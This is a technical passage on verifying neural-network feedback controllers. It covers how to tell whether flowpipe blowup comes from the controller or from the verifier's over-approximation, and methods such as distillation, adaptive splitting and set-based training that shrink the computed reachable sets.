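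*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment to a controlled test of L, but it varies the Lipschitz bound of the network that defines a Lyapunov function, not that of the controller. A Lyapunov function proves stability by decreasing along every trajectory, and the method uses it to certify a region from which an inverted pendulum is sure to settle. With the other settings fixed, raising the bound from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 reduced the area of this region from 1,511 to 558, 494 and 464. The total running time showed no steady trend. The experiment used one random seed and did not compute flowpipes.

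## How can one tell whether the controller or the over-approximation caused the blowup?

When a flowpipe blows up, the engineer knows the width C of the computed set but not the width T of the true reachable set, though T can be bounded from both sides. The true set contains every state that a real trajectory visits, so if such states span a width S, T is at least S. Any other valid over-approximation contains the true set, so if one has width C₂, T is at most C₂. The share of the computed width that is excess therefore lies between 1 − C₂/C and 1 − S/C.

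Published results allow this calculation for a sigmoid network that controls the plant x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁. In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot compared their tool, also called RINO, with others on this system. After seven seconds, the second version of ReachNN gave a range for x₁ that was 0.118 wide. RINO gave a range 0.052 wide and proved that x₁ covers a range at least 0.013 wide. The true width is therefore between 0.013 and 0.052, so between 56% and 89% of ReachNN's width is excess.

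One can find S through simulation and inner approximation, and C₂ by splitting the initial set or changing the tool. The closed-loop Jacobian can help with both. It makes sense to start with simulation and a Jacobian calculation because they usually take seconds.

### Two systems with the same flowpipe

The controller u = tanh(5x) has Lipschitz constant L = 5. With a control step of 0.1 seconds and an initial set from −0.1 to 0.1, it pushes neighbouring states apart in the plant x′ = u and pulls them together in the plant x′ = −u.

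A verifier that passes the controller's output to the plant as a plain interval computes the same flowpipe for both. If the current set runs from −r to r, the inputs run from −tanh(5r) to tanh(5r). That interval is symmetric, so the next half-width is r + 0.1·tanh(5r) regardless of the plant's sign. After ten steps the computed set is ±0.97.

For x′ = u, this is exactly the true reachable set. For x′ = −u, however, the outermost state moves to r − 0.1·tanh(5r). After ten steps the true set is ±0.0001, so the flowpipe is about 9,000 times too wide. The table shows the test results for each system after ten steps.

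| Test | x′ = u | x′ = −u |
|---|---|---|
| Original flowpipe | ±0.97 | ±0.97 |
| 21 simulated trajectories | ±0.97 | ±0.0001 |
| Inner approximation from exact slope bounds | ±0.26 | ±0.0001 |
| Initial set in 2 pieces | ±0.97 | ±0.79 |
| Initial set in 20 pieces | ±0.97 | ±0.25 |
| Initial set in 200 pieces | ±0.97 | ±0.029 |
| Tool that keeps the controller's slope | ±0.97 | ±0.0002 |
| Closed-loop slope over ten steps | 2.6 to 58 | 0.0010 to 0.0013 |

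### Simulate, and search for extreme states

If simulated states nearly fill the flowpipe, as for x′ = u, the spread is real and a better verifier could not remove it. If they fill only a small part, as for x′ = −u, either the flowpipe is too wide or the simulation missed the extreme states. The gap between the simulated states and the flowpipe is therefore an upper limit on the over-approximation.

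Simulating only the ends or corners of the initial set can miss growth caused by a steep sampled controller. Take x′ = u with u = −tanh(100x), a control step of 0.1 and an initial set from −0.05 to 0.05. The two ends swap places in one step, so simulating only them suggests that the set keeps its width. However, the state 0.018 moves to −0.077, outside the initial set, because it receives almost the full input while starting closer to zero.

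Random sampling also finds extreme states less reliably as the number of state variables grows. Suppose the final value of one variable is the sum of 12 initial deviations, each between −1 and 1. It can reach 12, but the largest value among 1,000 random samples is typically a little over 6. An engineer who relied on those samples would wrongly attribute about half the width of an exact flowpipe to over-approximation. A directed search finds extremes more effectively. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, search for them with adversarial methods from robust deep learning and prove that their sets converge to the convex hull of the true reachable set. A finite run can still miss an extreme, and the convex hull fills in any hollows in the true set.

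Padding the sampled final states can turn them into a guaranteed over-approximation. With 21 evenly spaced starting states between −0.1 and 0.1, every other starting state is within 0.005 of one of them. If the closed loop stretches distances by at most a factor K over the horizon, every final state is within 0.005K of a sampled one. Combining separate Lipschitz constants for the plant and controller gives K = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, for both systems, and so a padding of 0.29. For x′ = −u, this is enough to prove that at least 70% of the flowpipe's width is excess. But with 21 values per state variable, the grid needs about 194,000 trajectories for four variables and 7 × 10¹⁵ for 12.

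*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and Bonalli, 2021) presents a method that pads the convex hull of random samples by a chosen distance ε. Its accuracy guarantees apply to a finite number of samples, but hold only with high probability.

The comparison should use widths as well as areas, because areas can exaggerate the excess. For the sigmoid benchmark B1, Zhang and colleagues list an area of 0.303 for the states found by their 1,000-point search, 21 for Verisig 2.0 and 145 for the second version of ReachNN. If the unit is 10⁻⁴, these areas match the boxes that Goubault and Putot computed for the network described above, and RINO's box has an area of about 15, almost 50 times the searched area. Yet Goubault and Putot found RINO's range for x₁ almost indistinguishable from the sampled one. The states lie close to a curve, so even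 a box with the correct width and height would be mostly empty.

### Compute an inner approximation

An inner approximation contains only states the system actually reaches. RINO computes one from bounds on slopes. Let F(x₀) be one state variable at time t as a function of a single uncertain initial value x₀, which lies within r of a centre c. If the slope of F is at least m throughout, then F rises by at least mr from the centre to the upper end and falls by at least mr from the centre to the lower end. Since F is continuous, it takes every value from F(c) − mr to F(c) + mr. If the slope is also at most M, F stays between F(c) − Mr and F(c) + Mr. With several uncertain variables, RINO adds up one such term for each.

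For x′ = u, the slope of the ten-step map is at least 2.58 across the initial set, so the true reachable set widened from ±0.1 to at least ±0.258. This bound is much smaller than the true range of ±0.97 because the slope at the ends of the initial set is far below its average.

Two simulated trajectories can show something similar for a single variable. If one ends at −0.97 and the other at 0.97, continuity implies that every value in between is reached from some starting state. But an ordinary simulator makes rounding and integration errors, whereas RINO's bounds account for them. Unlike a finite set of simulations, RINO can also certify that every point in a two- or three-dimensional region is reachable, and that certain values remain reachable whatever a disturbance does.

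An inner approximation can show whether a failure is real. For the sigmoid network, Goubault and Putot considered the requirement that x₁ never exceed 1. The over-approximation crossed that limit, which doesn't prove a violation, but the inner approximation crossed it too, which does. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes inner approximations, computed backward in time, of the set of states that must reach the target under a given network. If the initial set lies inside such an approximation, the system reaches its target, and any failure to prove this by forward analysis is due to over-approximation.

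An empty inner approximation, however, doesn't show whether the controller or the over-approximation caused the blowup. RINO can't compute F(c) exactly, so it encloses it in an interval. If that interval has half-width s, the certified range shrinks to mr − s on each side and disappears when s exceeds mr. For x′ = −u, mr is only 0.0001, so any s above that empties the set. The method is therefore most likely to fail when the closed loop contracts strongly, which is also when a wide flowpipe is most misleading.

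In Goubault and Putot's main runs, RINO found a non-empty inner range for 15 of 40 state variables. Its best result was on the adaptive cruise control benchmark, where the inner and outer ranges matched to the printed precision for three variables. Those three describe the car in front, which the network does not influence. For the controlled car, the inner range covered 74% of the outer range for position and was empty for speed and acceleration.

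Other methods avoid slope bounds but are not easy to apply to steep sampled controllers. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2024) computes inner approximations for ordinary differential equations by excluding every state reachable from the boundary of the initial set. This works because trajectories of a differential equation never merge, so the boundary of the initial set becomes the boundary of the reachable set. But under the sampled controller u = −tanh(100x), the state that travels farthest starts in the interior of the initial set.

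For ReLU networks, the reachable set can sometimes be computed exactly. Vincent and Schwager (2022) do this in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* by enumerating the regions on which a network is linear. If the plant model is also a ReLU network, as in their learned model of an oscillator, the whole loop is one larger network, and the engineer can measure how much the over-approximation adds to the exact reachable set. The number of regions limits this method to small systems and short horizons.

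### Split the initial set

Splitting the initial set into pieces and running the verifier on each one doesn't change the union of the true reachable sets, so if the union of the computed sets becomes much narrower, the width removed was over-approximation. For x′ = −u, using 200 pieces reduces the computed set from ±0.97 to ±0.029, which proves that at least 97% of the original width was over-approximation. For x′ = u, the computed set stays at ±0.97 for any number of pieces.

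The test depends on comparing the union of the pieces' flowpipes with the flowpipe computed before splitting. A smaller initial set has a smaller true reachable set, so each piece's flowpipe usually narrows even when the trajectories really do spread apart. In the system x′ = u, the flowpipe for the piece from 0.09 to 0.1 ends up only about 0.03 wide, although the union is as wide as before.

A split that changes little is harder to interpret. With two pieces, the flowpipe for x′ = −u shrinks by only 18%, which could be mistaken for evidence that most of the spread is real. The interval method multiplies the width of a small piece by about 58 over ten steps, so the pieces must start narrow enough to stay narrow after that growth. From 20 pieces to 200, the union shrinks almost in proportion to the width of the pieces, a sign that the remaining width is still mostly excess.

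Harapanahalli and colleagues report reachable-set areas after five control steps for a linear plant with two state variables and a small ReLU controller. With ReachLP, a tool that bounds the network with linear functions, the area fell from 0.15 to 0.010 when the initial set was split into 16 pieces instead of 4. Their own method reached 0.0075. Since all these sets contain the true reachable set, at least 95% of the area computed with four pieces was over-approximation. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) similarly found that the gain from splitting outweighed the looser bounds of a fast method.

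With 12 uncertain variables, halving each one's range takes 4,096 runs, and the pieces are still half as wide as the original ranges, as coarse as the two-piece split above. An engineer can split only the few variables that matter most, but if the result hardly changes, the excess may come from the variables left unsplit.

### Keep the network and change the tool

Changing the tool, polynomial degree or integration step gives another valid over-approximation of the same system. For the two tanh systems, suppose a second tool models the controller by a straight line with the slope of tanh(5x) at the edge of the current set, plus an error interval, which keeps the relation between state and input. The computed set is then ±0.0002 for x′ = −u but still ±0.97 for x′ = u.

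If a second tool computes a narrower flowpipe, this proves that the first one included states the system cannot reach. Agreement between the tools is weaker evidence that the flowpipe is tight, since both may over-approximate in the same way. For example, two tools that both discard the relation between state and input would agree on ±0.97 for x′ = −u.

Goubault and Putot's tests show how much the integration step can matter. With steps limited to between 0.001 and 0.02 seconds, depending on the benchmark, Verisig 2.0 completed all 12 closed-loop problems for which they give detailed results from the tool. With a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, it completed two and stopped on the other ten because its sets had become too imprecise. The networks and plants were the same, so a steep controller alone cannot explain those ten failures.

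Shorter time steps do not always tighten the computed ranges. For the tanh network on the same plant as before, reducing RINO's step from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds widened the range for x₁ from 0.12 to 0.24 and the range for x₂ from 0.05 to 0.22. Goubault and Putot explain that a shorter step improves the Taylor approximation but makes the tool simplify its sets more often. Both longer and shorter steps are therefore worth trying before attributing the blowup to the controller.

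One can also combine results from several tools. On that tanh network, Verisig 2.0 gave the narrower range for x₁ and RINO gave the narrower range for x₂. Both tools' ranges are valid, so the box that uses the narrower range for each variable is valid too.

The test requires the network to stay fixed. Huang and colleagues retrained the network in their pendulum experiment. Retraining can also change the true reachable set, so their comparison cannot show whether the controller or the over-approximation caused the blowup.

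### Multiply the closed-loop Jacobian

The Jacobian of one control step describes how a small change in the state at the start of the step alters the state at the end. If M is this matrix, it starts as the identity and follows

M′ = (∂f/∂x)·M + (∂f/∂u)·κ′(xᵢ),

where κ′(xᵢ) is the network's slope at the state xᵢ that it sampled. Multiplying the matrices of successive steps along a simulated trajectory gives the sensitivity of the final state to the initial one. The order matters: an engineer should multiply the matrices first and take a norm at the end, because multiplying the norms discards rotations and cancellations.

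In the tanh examples, M is a single number, 1 + 0.5(1 − tanh²(5x)) for x′ = u and 1 − 0.5(1 − tanh²(5x)) for x′ = −u. For x′ = −u, the product over ten steps is between 0.0010 and 0.0013, while the flowpipe grew by a factor of 9.7. No trajectory is sensitive enough to account for that growth. For x′ = u, the product is 58 for the trajectory that starts at zero and 2.6 for the one that starts at 0.1. The true growth of 9.7 is the average of the product over the initial set, so a single trajectory can considerably overstate or understate the spread.

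This test scales better with dimension than splitting does. A system with 12 state variables needs only a 12 × 12 matrix per step. The signs of the entries in a variable's row also suggest which corner of the initial box to simulate to push that variable to its extreme. However, the calculation is local, so it can miss a narrow steep region between trajectories or a jump in slope at a ReLU network's kink.

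Bounding the slopes over the whole flowpipe turns the estimate into a proof, even if the flowpipe has blown up. For x′ = −u, the slope of one step is at most 0.61 over the initial set, 0.69 over the next computed set and 0.80 over the one after that. The later bounds are close to 1, and the product of all ten is 0.28. Since a trajectory that starts at zero stays there, no trajectory can end more than 0.028 from zero, which proves that at least 97% of the flowpipe's width is excess.

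### When neither cause is enough alone

A controller may actually spread the states for a while, and this may push the computed set past the size at which the verifier's error grows without bound. For the earlier loop, x′ = x + u with u = −5x + 0.01(1 − cos 100x), that size is ±0.08 if the verifier bounds the error by curvature. The computed set blows up from any wider starting set, even though the loop itself always contracts.

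Now suppose the system first passes through a steep region of the network, where the true set doubles from ±0.05 to ±0.1 in one step, and the verifier tracks this doubling exactly. The table gives the computed half-width eight steps later, with and without the doubling, for this verifier and for one that bounds the error by slope.

| Growth in the steep region | Error bound from curvature | Error bound from slope |
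|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Doubling | 276 | 0.005 |

The blowup requires both the real doubling and the looser error bound. At the end of the run, the true set is at most ±0.005, so all the tests that compare final widths would identify the verifier as the cause. The verifier does cause the excess width, but using a controller without the steep region would also have prevented the failure.

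An engineer can compare how much the flowpipe and the simulated states widen at each step. In the steep region, both double in width. In the next step, the flowpipe widens by 11% while the simulated states move closer together. To test whether the real doubling contributed to the blowup, the engineer can restart the verifier after the steep region from a box half as wide. In this example, the restarted flowpipe shrinks, so the blowup depended on the width of the set. If the error grew by a constant factor per step, as it does with the interval method on small sets, the restart would only delay the blowup.

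### Proved bounds on the gap

The error bound that Harapanahalli and colleagues prove for continuously updated controllers is the closest thing to a theorem about this mixed case. Without disturbances, the distance between a true trajectory and the edges of the computed box at time t satisfies

distance ≤ exp(ct)·w + g·η·(exp(ct) − 1)/c.

Here w is the distance at time zero, η is the largest error in the bounds on the network, g is the strongest effect of the input on the box's edges, and c is the growth rate of the equations for those edges. With g = 1 and c = −2, the factors on w and η after one second are 0.14 and 0.43. With c = 2, they are 7.4 and 3.2, so the same growth rate amplifies both.

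The bound includes both the gap between the computed and true sets and the width of the true set, because even a perfect box has edges far from some trajectories. A positive c also does not prove that the true set expands, because c describes the box, not the system. The simpler, Lipschitz-based version gives c = 5 for both tanh systems, so it cannot distinguish them.

The tolerance ε that Entesari and colleagues prove for each step of ReachLipBnB also limits the total excess. With one state variable and a closed loop that stretches distances by at most a factor q per step, the excess at each end after n steps is at most

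ε(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

The accumulated error never exceeds 2ε for q = 0.5, but it can reach 113ε after ten steps for q = 1.5. A loop that actually spreads its states can therefore also magnify a small verification error. With several variables, the wrapping effect adds further error.

DeepNNC's error does not accumulate over the horizon. With several uncertain variables, Zhang and colleagues limit the error by adding up the tolerances of the nested searches, but that limit is only as reliable as the tool's sampled Lipschitz constant. RINO's inner and outer ranges provide a guaranteed limit after the run, because the outer range's excess width cannot be larger than the difference between the two. For x₁ under the sigmoid network, that difference is 0.039, three quarters of the outer range's width.

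## What reduces the blowup, and at what cost?

An engineer can reduce the blowup by retraining the controller to have a smaller Lipschitz constant, though the retrained controller may steer less well. The engineer can instead keep the controller and have the verifier bound its outputs more tightly, but each additional state variable multiplies the computing time this takes. Some recent methods run a verifier during training and penalise the size of the reachable sets it computes.

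### Distilling a gentler controller

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained network (the teacher) at sampled states. Fan and colleagues' method, verification-aware knowledge distillation, also aims to give the student a smaller Lipschitz bound. The method does not use the teacher's training data, so an engineer can apply it to a network from another supplier.

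Training minimises two quantities:

- the regression loss, which is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs
- the Lipschitz loss (L − L*)², where L is the student's layer-by-layer bound and L* is a target chosen by the user.

Minimising a weighted sum of the two would be simpler, but good weights are hard to find. Fan and colleagues instead compute the gradient of each loss, g₁ for regression and g₂ for the Lipschitz loss, and combine them according to the angle between them:

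1. If g₁·g₂ is positive, the aims agree. The update follows the line that bisects the angle between the gradients, and its length is the average of their projections onto that line. A small step reduces both losses.
2. If g₁·g₂ is negative and the regression loss is above a tolerance, accuracy has priority. The update is the part of g₁ perpendicular to g₂, which is g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂. A small step improves the fit and leaves L almost unchanged.
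3. If g₁·g₂ is negative and the regression loss is below the tolerance, the update is the part of g₂ perpendicular to g₁. A small step then lowers L and leaves the fit almost unchanged.

(The published formulas omit the square on the norm, presumably by mistake, since the result would not be perpendicular without it.)

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for the fit and g₂ = (−6, 8) for the Lipschitz term. Their sum is (−5, 8), and a step against it would make the fit worse because g₂ is ten times as long as g₁. The part of g₁ perpendicular to g₂ is (0.64, 0.48). A small step against it keeps 64% of the improvement in fit that g₁ alone would give, and L stays the same. The length of g₂ doesn't affect this result, so the Lipschitz term needs no tuned weight.

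For the car in the corridor, Fan and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.05 and queried the teacher at 100,000 states per iteration. A target of 100 produced the student with that bound, and a target of 0 produced the one with a bound of 13.1, which ReachNN proved safe. If the tolerance applies to the mean squared difference, as the definition suggests, the student's steering may typically differ from the teacher's by 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. The pseudocode sums the squared differences instead of averaging them, which would be far stricter, but a student that close to the teacher would be unlikely to turn more slowly than the teacher, as this one does. A small average also allows large differences at a few states. In this case, making the proof possible meant that the car passes closer to the obstacle.

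### How much distillation helped

The second version of ReachNN offers distillation as an option. Huang and colleagues report running times without the distillation, which took 245 seconds on average. The last column of the table adds this time to theirs.

| System and network | Before | After | After, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant from the nine runs, with an avoid set | Unknown, 12,718 s | Proved, 103 s | 348 s |
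| Same plant, tanh benchmark | Unknown, 76 s | Proved, 70 s | 315 s |
| Another benchmark plant, tanh | Unknown, 71 s | Proved, 69 s | 314 s |
| TORA, ReLU | Proved, 1,126 s | Proved, 12 s | 257 s |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh | Proved, 1,410 s | Proved, 674 s | 919 s |

For the system in the first row, verification failed after three and a half hours with the original network but succeeded in under six minutes with the distilled one. However, the regression tolerance was 0.4, eight times the car's. For TORA, distillation made verification 94 times faster for one network but only twice as fast for the other, so an engineer can't predict the speedup.

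*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to blend several existing controllers into a teacher, then distils the teacher into a single student network. The paper compares two such students. One learned by ordinary regression. The other learned with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of its squared weights, and adversarial training. In a random share of its updates, the input state was shifted in the direction that most increased the error, and the student was trained to match the teacher's output for the original state.

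| System | L, ordinary student | L, robust student | Verification, ordinary student | Verification, robust student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (two state variables) | 20.5 | 7.6 | About 11 hours | About 32 minutes |
| Three-variable system | 12.1 | 7.1 | Crashed after 12 reachable sets | Completed within minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 126.1 | 72.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

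For the oscillator, the task was to compute an invariant set, meaning a set of states that no trajectory leaves. The ordinary student's Lipschitz bound is 2.7 times the robust student's, which would require about 7 times as many samples in two dimensions, but the computation took about 20 times as long. Wang and colleagues used higher-degree polynomials for the ordinary student, and they note that a steeper controller also needs more pieces and more work in later stages. The ordinary student's error bound was still slightly larger than the robust student's, so its invariant set was more conservative.

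Wang and colleagues attribute the crash on the three-variable system, a memory fault, to the large Lipschitz constant. The bound of 12.1 is not large in itself. ReachNN proved the car safe with a bound of 13.1, although constants for different plants are not comparable.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of L, because adversarial training and weight decay changed the controllers in other ways. The oscillator's robust student used 9% less control energy in normal operation and 84% less under adversarial attacks, so its trajectories, and therefore its true reachable set, probably differ from the ordinary student's. The earlier pendulum experiment, in which retraining also stopped a blowup, has the same limitation.

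### A proof about a different network

A proof about the student does not apply to the teacher, so distillation can leave the original controller unverified. Fan and colleagues reply that the engineer can install the student, so that the verified network controls the system. This solves the problem if the student performs well enough and the engineer is free to replace the teacher.

If the teacher must remain the deployed controller, the engineer needs a bound Δ on the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs over every state in the flowpipe. Adding Δ to the controller error makes the student's flowpipe valid for the teacher. In the scalar loop x′ = x + u with u = −5x, this extra error widens the set by at most Δ/4 on each side in the long run, so a difference of 0.2 adds at most 0.05 per side.

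Proving Δ can be hard, because it must hold at states nobody has sampled. If the teacher is steep, the difference between the networks is steep too, and a grid like ReachNN's has to be just as fine. But the engineer has to prove Δ only once for the whole region, and its error does not pass through the feedback loop during the computation.

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) replace the proof with a statistical bound. Their teacher controllers choose actions from camera images, which supply thousands of inputs and have no usable equations to describe them. The student controllers receive only the physical state, such as position and velocity, and are trained with Fan and colleagues' distillation method. POLAR then computes each student's reachable sets.

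To bound the difference, Geng and colleagues run teacher and student from 60 random starting states in each region and record the largest distance between each pair of trajectories. They then pad the student's reachable sets by the 58th smallest of the 60 distances. This technique, conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For one new starting state drawn in the same way, the distance stays within the bound with at least 95% probability.

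Geng and colleagues make a stronger claim in their theorem, that the padded sets contain the teacher's entire reachable set with that probability, but their argument supports only the statement about a single random start. If 2% of starting states led to very different trajectories, a sample of 60 would usually contain at most two of them, and the 58th distance would exclude them. The padded sets are therefore good evidence of safety for most starts, but they are not over-approximations in the sense used by ReachNN or CORA. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical step weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

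Another variant added the difference to the control input at every step instead of padding the final sets. The table gives the share of regions found safe in simulation that each method verified when several student networks divided the initial set among them.

| System | Padding the trajectories | Padding the control input |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 79% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 72% | 27% |
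| Pole on a cart | 75% | 72% |

Padding the input does worse partly because the extra width re-enters the loop at each step and the plant can amplify it. All the runs for one system took about six hours with either method.

Distillation can also involve a tradeoff between a smaller Lipschitz bound and a more accurate student. When the student's reachable sets are too wide, the program halves the bound and retrains. Geng and colleagues report that this almost always tightens the sets, but it may make the student a worse copy and increase the padding. If the padding is too large, the program splits the region and trains a separate student for each piece.

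### How gentle a controller can be

Some plants need a controller whose Lipschitz constant L is at least some minimum value. In the plant x′ = x + u with a control step of 0.1 seconds, two states a distance d apart receive inputs that differ by at most L·d, so at the next sampling time they are at least (1.105 − 0.105L)d apart. If L is below 1, this factor exceeds 1 and the true reachable set grows at every step with any network. With L = 0.5, it grows at least 5.3% per step and almost eightfold in 40 steps. For a plant x′ = ax + bu with positive a, the same calculation gives a minimum L of a/|b|.

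Balancing a pole requires a higher minimum L. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the pole's angular acceleration near the upright position is proportional to 9.8θ − u/1.1, where θ is the tilt and u is the force on the cart. Any feedback that stabilises the pole needs a slope of more than 9.8 × 1.1 ≈ 10.8 with respect to the tilt, so L must also exceed 10.8. Their robust student has a bound of 72.5, almost seven times this minimum, so the minimum alone does not explain why training stopped there. Part of the gap may be due to looseness in the layer-by-layer bound.

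Even when the plant is stable, the task may require a minimum Lipschitz constant. If a car must change its steering input from 0 to 1 within half a unit of distance, its controller needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 2. A controller with L = 0 would steer at the same angle everywhere, so the target of L* = 0 in the car experiment only means making L as low as possible.

Lowering the controller's gain cannot eliminate the blowup if the verifier treats the control input as an independent interval, because the controller needs a minimum gain to keep the true set from growing. In the scalar loop, lowering the gain from 5 to 1 reduces the computed set's growth from 63% to 21% per step. A gain below 1 would slow that growth further, but the true set would then grow too.

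Lowering the controller's Lipschitz constant L can help or hurt a verifier that keeps the relation between state and input, so the lowest L the task permits is not always the best choice. If u = −tanh(Kx) and K falls from 5 to 2, the controller curves less, and a linear model can handle sets up to ±0.65 instead of ±0.42. But the feedback also contracts the set less. If the error is a fixed fraction of the controller's range, the set starts to grow when that fraction reaches 0.5 instead of 0.8.

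### Splitting sets only where they grow

An engineer who has to keep the controller can split the initial set into smaller boxes. Splitting was useful earlier as a test of over-approximation, but it is also a remedy, provided the boxes stay few enough. Harapanahalli and colleagues save boxes by splitting only at the times and places where the computed set grows. At each control step, their program does the following for each box:

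1. Integrate the box over a fraction of the step, such as a tenth, and measure how much it widens.
2. Assume that it keeps growing at this rate and predict its width at the end of the step.
3. If the prediction exceeds a limit set by the user, return to the start of the step and halve the box along every state variable. Treat each piece in the same way, up to a maximum number of splits.
4. Otherwise, integrate the box to the end of the step.

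Halving a box along all n state variables produces 2ⁿ pieces. Two rounds of splitting make 16 pieces with two variables, 256 with four and almost 17 million with twelve.

Bounding the network usually takes most of the time, so the program can save time by reusing a large box's network bounds for the smaller boxes inside it. In one experiment on a plant with two state variables, it could split the set into up to 4,096 boxes while keeping network bounds for at most 16 larger ones. It took 0.83 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for ReachLP with 16 equal pieces, and its final set was a quarter smaller than ReachLP's.

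Adaptive splitting helped less for a vehicle with four state variables. A uniform split into 256 boxes took 4.3 seconds, while the adaptive version took 3.3 seconds and reduced the volume of the final set by 2%. Allowing wider boxes cut the time to 2.6 seconds but made the volume 23% larger than with the uniform split. At similar precision, adaptive splitting saved about a fifth of the time, which would not offset the sixteenfold increase in computation from another full round of splitting.

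A steeper controller can require more boxes in a proof. For u = −tanh(Kx) and an initial set of ±0.1, a straight-line model needs no splitting at K = 5, because the set is already smaller than the threshold at which the model's error diverges. At K = 15, the threshold is ±0.058, so two pieces are enough. At K = 19, it is ±0.007, and the set needs 15 pieces. If each of four state variables needed the same division, the totals would be 1, 16 and 50,625 boxes.

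Splitting is less effective if the verifier drops the relation between state and input, because the set then grows by a roughly constant factor at each control step, whatever its size. Halving the box width in every dimension delays the blowup by 3.6 steps at K = 1 but only 1.4 at K = 5. With four state variables, each halving multiplies the number of boxes by 16, so splitting soon becomes impractical over a long horizon. For such a verifier, keeping the relation between state and input is a better use of effort than splitting.

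### Higher degrees and shorter steps

Raising the polynomial degree can also tighten the enclosure of a curved controller. For a smooth controller, the standard error bound for a Bernstein polynomial is proportional to the square of the box's width and inversely proportional to the degree. Halving the box's width along every variable therefore quarters the bound, as does quadrupling the degree.

With four state variables, a polynomial of degree 3 in each has 256 coefficients. Halving the box in every direction requires 16 such polynomials, or 4,096 coefficients. Quadrupling the degree instead requires one polynomial with 28,561 coefficients, which the plant's integrator must carry through the flowpipe. Splitting therefore uses fewer coefficients, and the boxes can run in parallel. Neither change reduces the sampling term in ReachNN's error bound, which depends on a Lipschitz constant, unless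 the smaller boxes also have smaller local constants or the tool uses a finer grid.

A shorter integration step reduces the integration error ρ in the earlier recursion because the integrator follows the plant's motion more accurately. It does not reduce the controller error ε, which the tool fixes when it encloses the network at the start of the control step. If most of the excess comes from a steep network, halving the integration step doubles the work for little benefit. RINO's ranges even widened with a shorter step.

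The control step is part of the system, so changing it means verifying a different controller. Sampling more often can prevent a steep controller from overshooting, but the verifier then has to enclose the network more often. In the scalar loop, these extra enclosures widened an interval method's flowpipe. Storing remainders symbolically avoids some of this widening without changing the controller or its sampling.

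### Training on the computed sets

Training can also penalise the verifier's flowpipe directly. *Verification in the Loop* does this numerically, by recomputing the reachable set for each small change to the controller's parameters.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) avoids these repeated runs by bounding the closed loop with CROWN, whose formulas are differentiable with respect to the network's weights. One pass through the formulas gives the reachable sets, and ordinary backpropagation shows how to change each weight to shrink them. Training on an oscillator took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for the numerical approach.

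The training loss rewards progress towards the goal and penalises overlap with obstacles. A further term adds up the volumes of the computed boxes over all time steps. To test this term, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a unicycle, with volume weights of 4 and 0.05. Sampled trajectories suggested that the two had almost identical behaviour and true reachable sets, but the computed boxes were much tighter for the controller with the larger weight. This is good evidence that training can reduce over-approximation without changing how the vehicle behaves.

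Another of their experiments shows a limit to what a gentler controller could achieve. An affine controller (a linear function of the state plus a constant) steered the unicycle to its goal without any sampled trajectory hitting an obstacle, but the computed sets overlapped an obstacle. CROWN represents an affine controller exactly, so the excess must have come from the plant's nonlinear motion or from enclosing each set in a box. A network with three hidden layers, trained with the same method, reached the goal with sets that stayed clear of the obstacles. It was easier to verify, despite being more complicated, because it steered the vehicle along a path where the bounds stayed tight.

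An additional term can stop the growth entirely by penalising changes in the box from one step to the next, late in the trajectory. In one run, the computed box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. Every state in the earlier box therefore stays in it at all later steps, and the verifier can stop. The same method trained a controller for a quadrotor with six state variables, whose computed sets avoided two obstacles over 20 steps.

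Wendl, Koller, Ladner and Althoff, in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the controller's output set during training instead of the reachable set. They surround each visited state with a small box, pass the box through the network as a zonotope, and penalise the logarithm of the output's width. The resulting controllers remained verifiable under perturbations up to nine times as large as those standard training could handle.

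The navigation task from the 2026 competition appears in their experiments too, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach gave much the same results there. NNV, which was not in the competition, took 1,903 seconds to verify the set-trained controller and could not verify the standard one. The benefit therefore extended beyond the zonotopes used in training. Some of the benefit comes from a real change in behaviour, since small perturbations drove the standard controller into the obstacle.

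The simplest version of the method took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as standard reinforcement learning. A version that also passes sets through the critic, the network that estimates future rewards, took four to five times as long. Its controllers were also more cautious. A quadrotor that moves vertically reached its goal later, and the method's controllers sometimes performed worse than standard ones when perturbations were small or absent.

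Wendl and colleagues also tested adversarial training. It protected controllers against the attacks used in training but did not improve the performance CORA could prove. The adversarial part of Cocktail's training may therefore have contributed little to its shorter verification times, although the plants and training methods differ.

### Is this better than penalising L?

No published experiment appears to compare the two penalties on the same plant. Chaudhury and colleagues compare their method with the numerical approach and vary the weights in their loss, while Wendl and colleagues compare theirs with standard and adversarial training. There are some mathematical reasons to expect a difference, though it depends on which set the training penalises.

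Penalising the width of the output set is close to penalising a local Lipschitz constant. If the network is linear over a box of half-width r, its output varies by ±r times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the local Lipschitz constant when the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. Unlike the layer-by-layer bound that distillation reduces, this constant applies only around states the controller visits, and it accounts for weights that cancel. When the network has kinks or bends inside the box, the computed width also includes the enclosure's approximation error, so training reduces that too. But the penalty doesn't account for whether the feedback pulls states together or pushes them apart.

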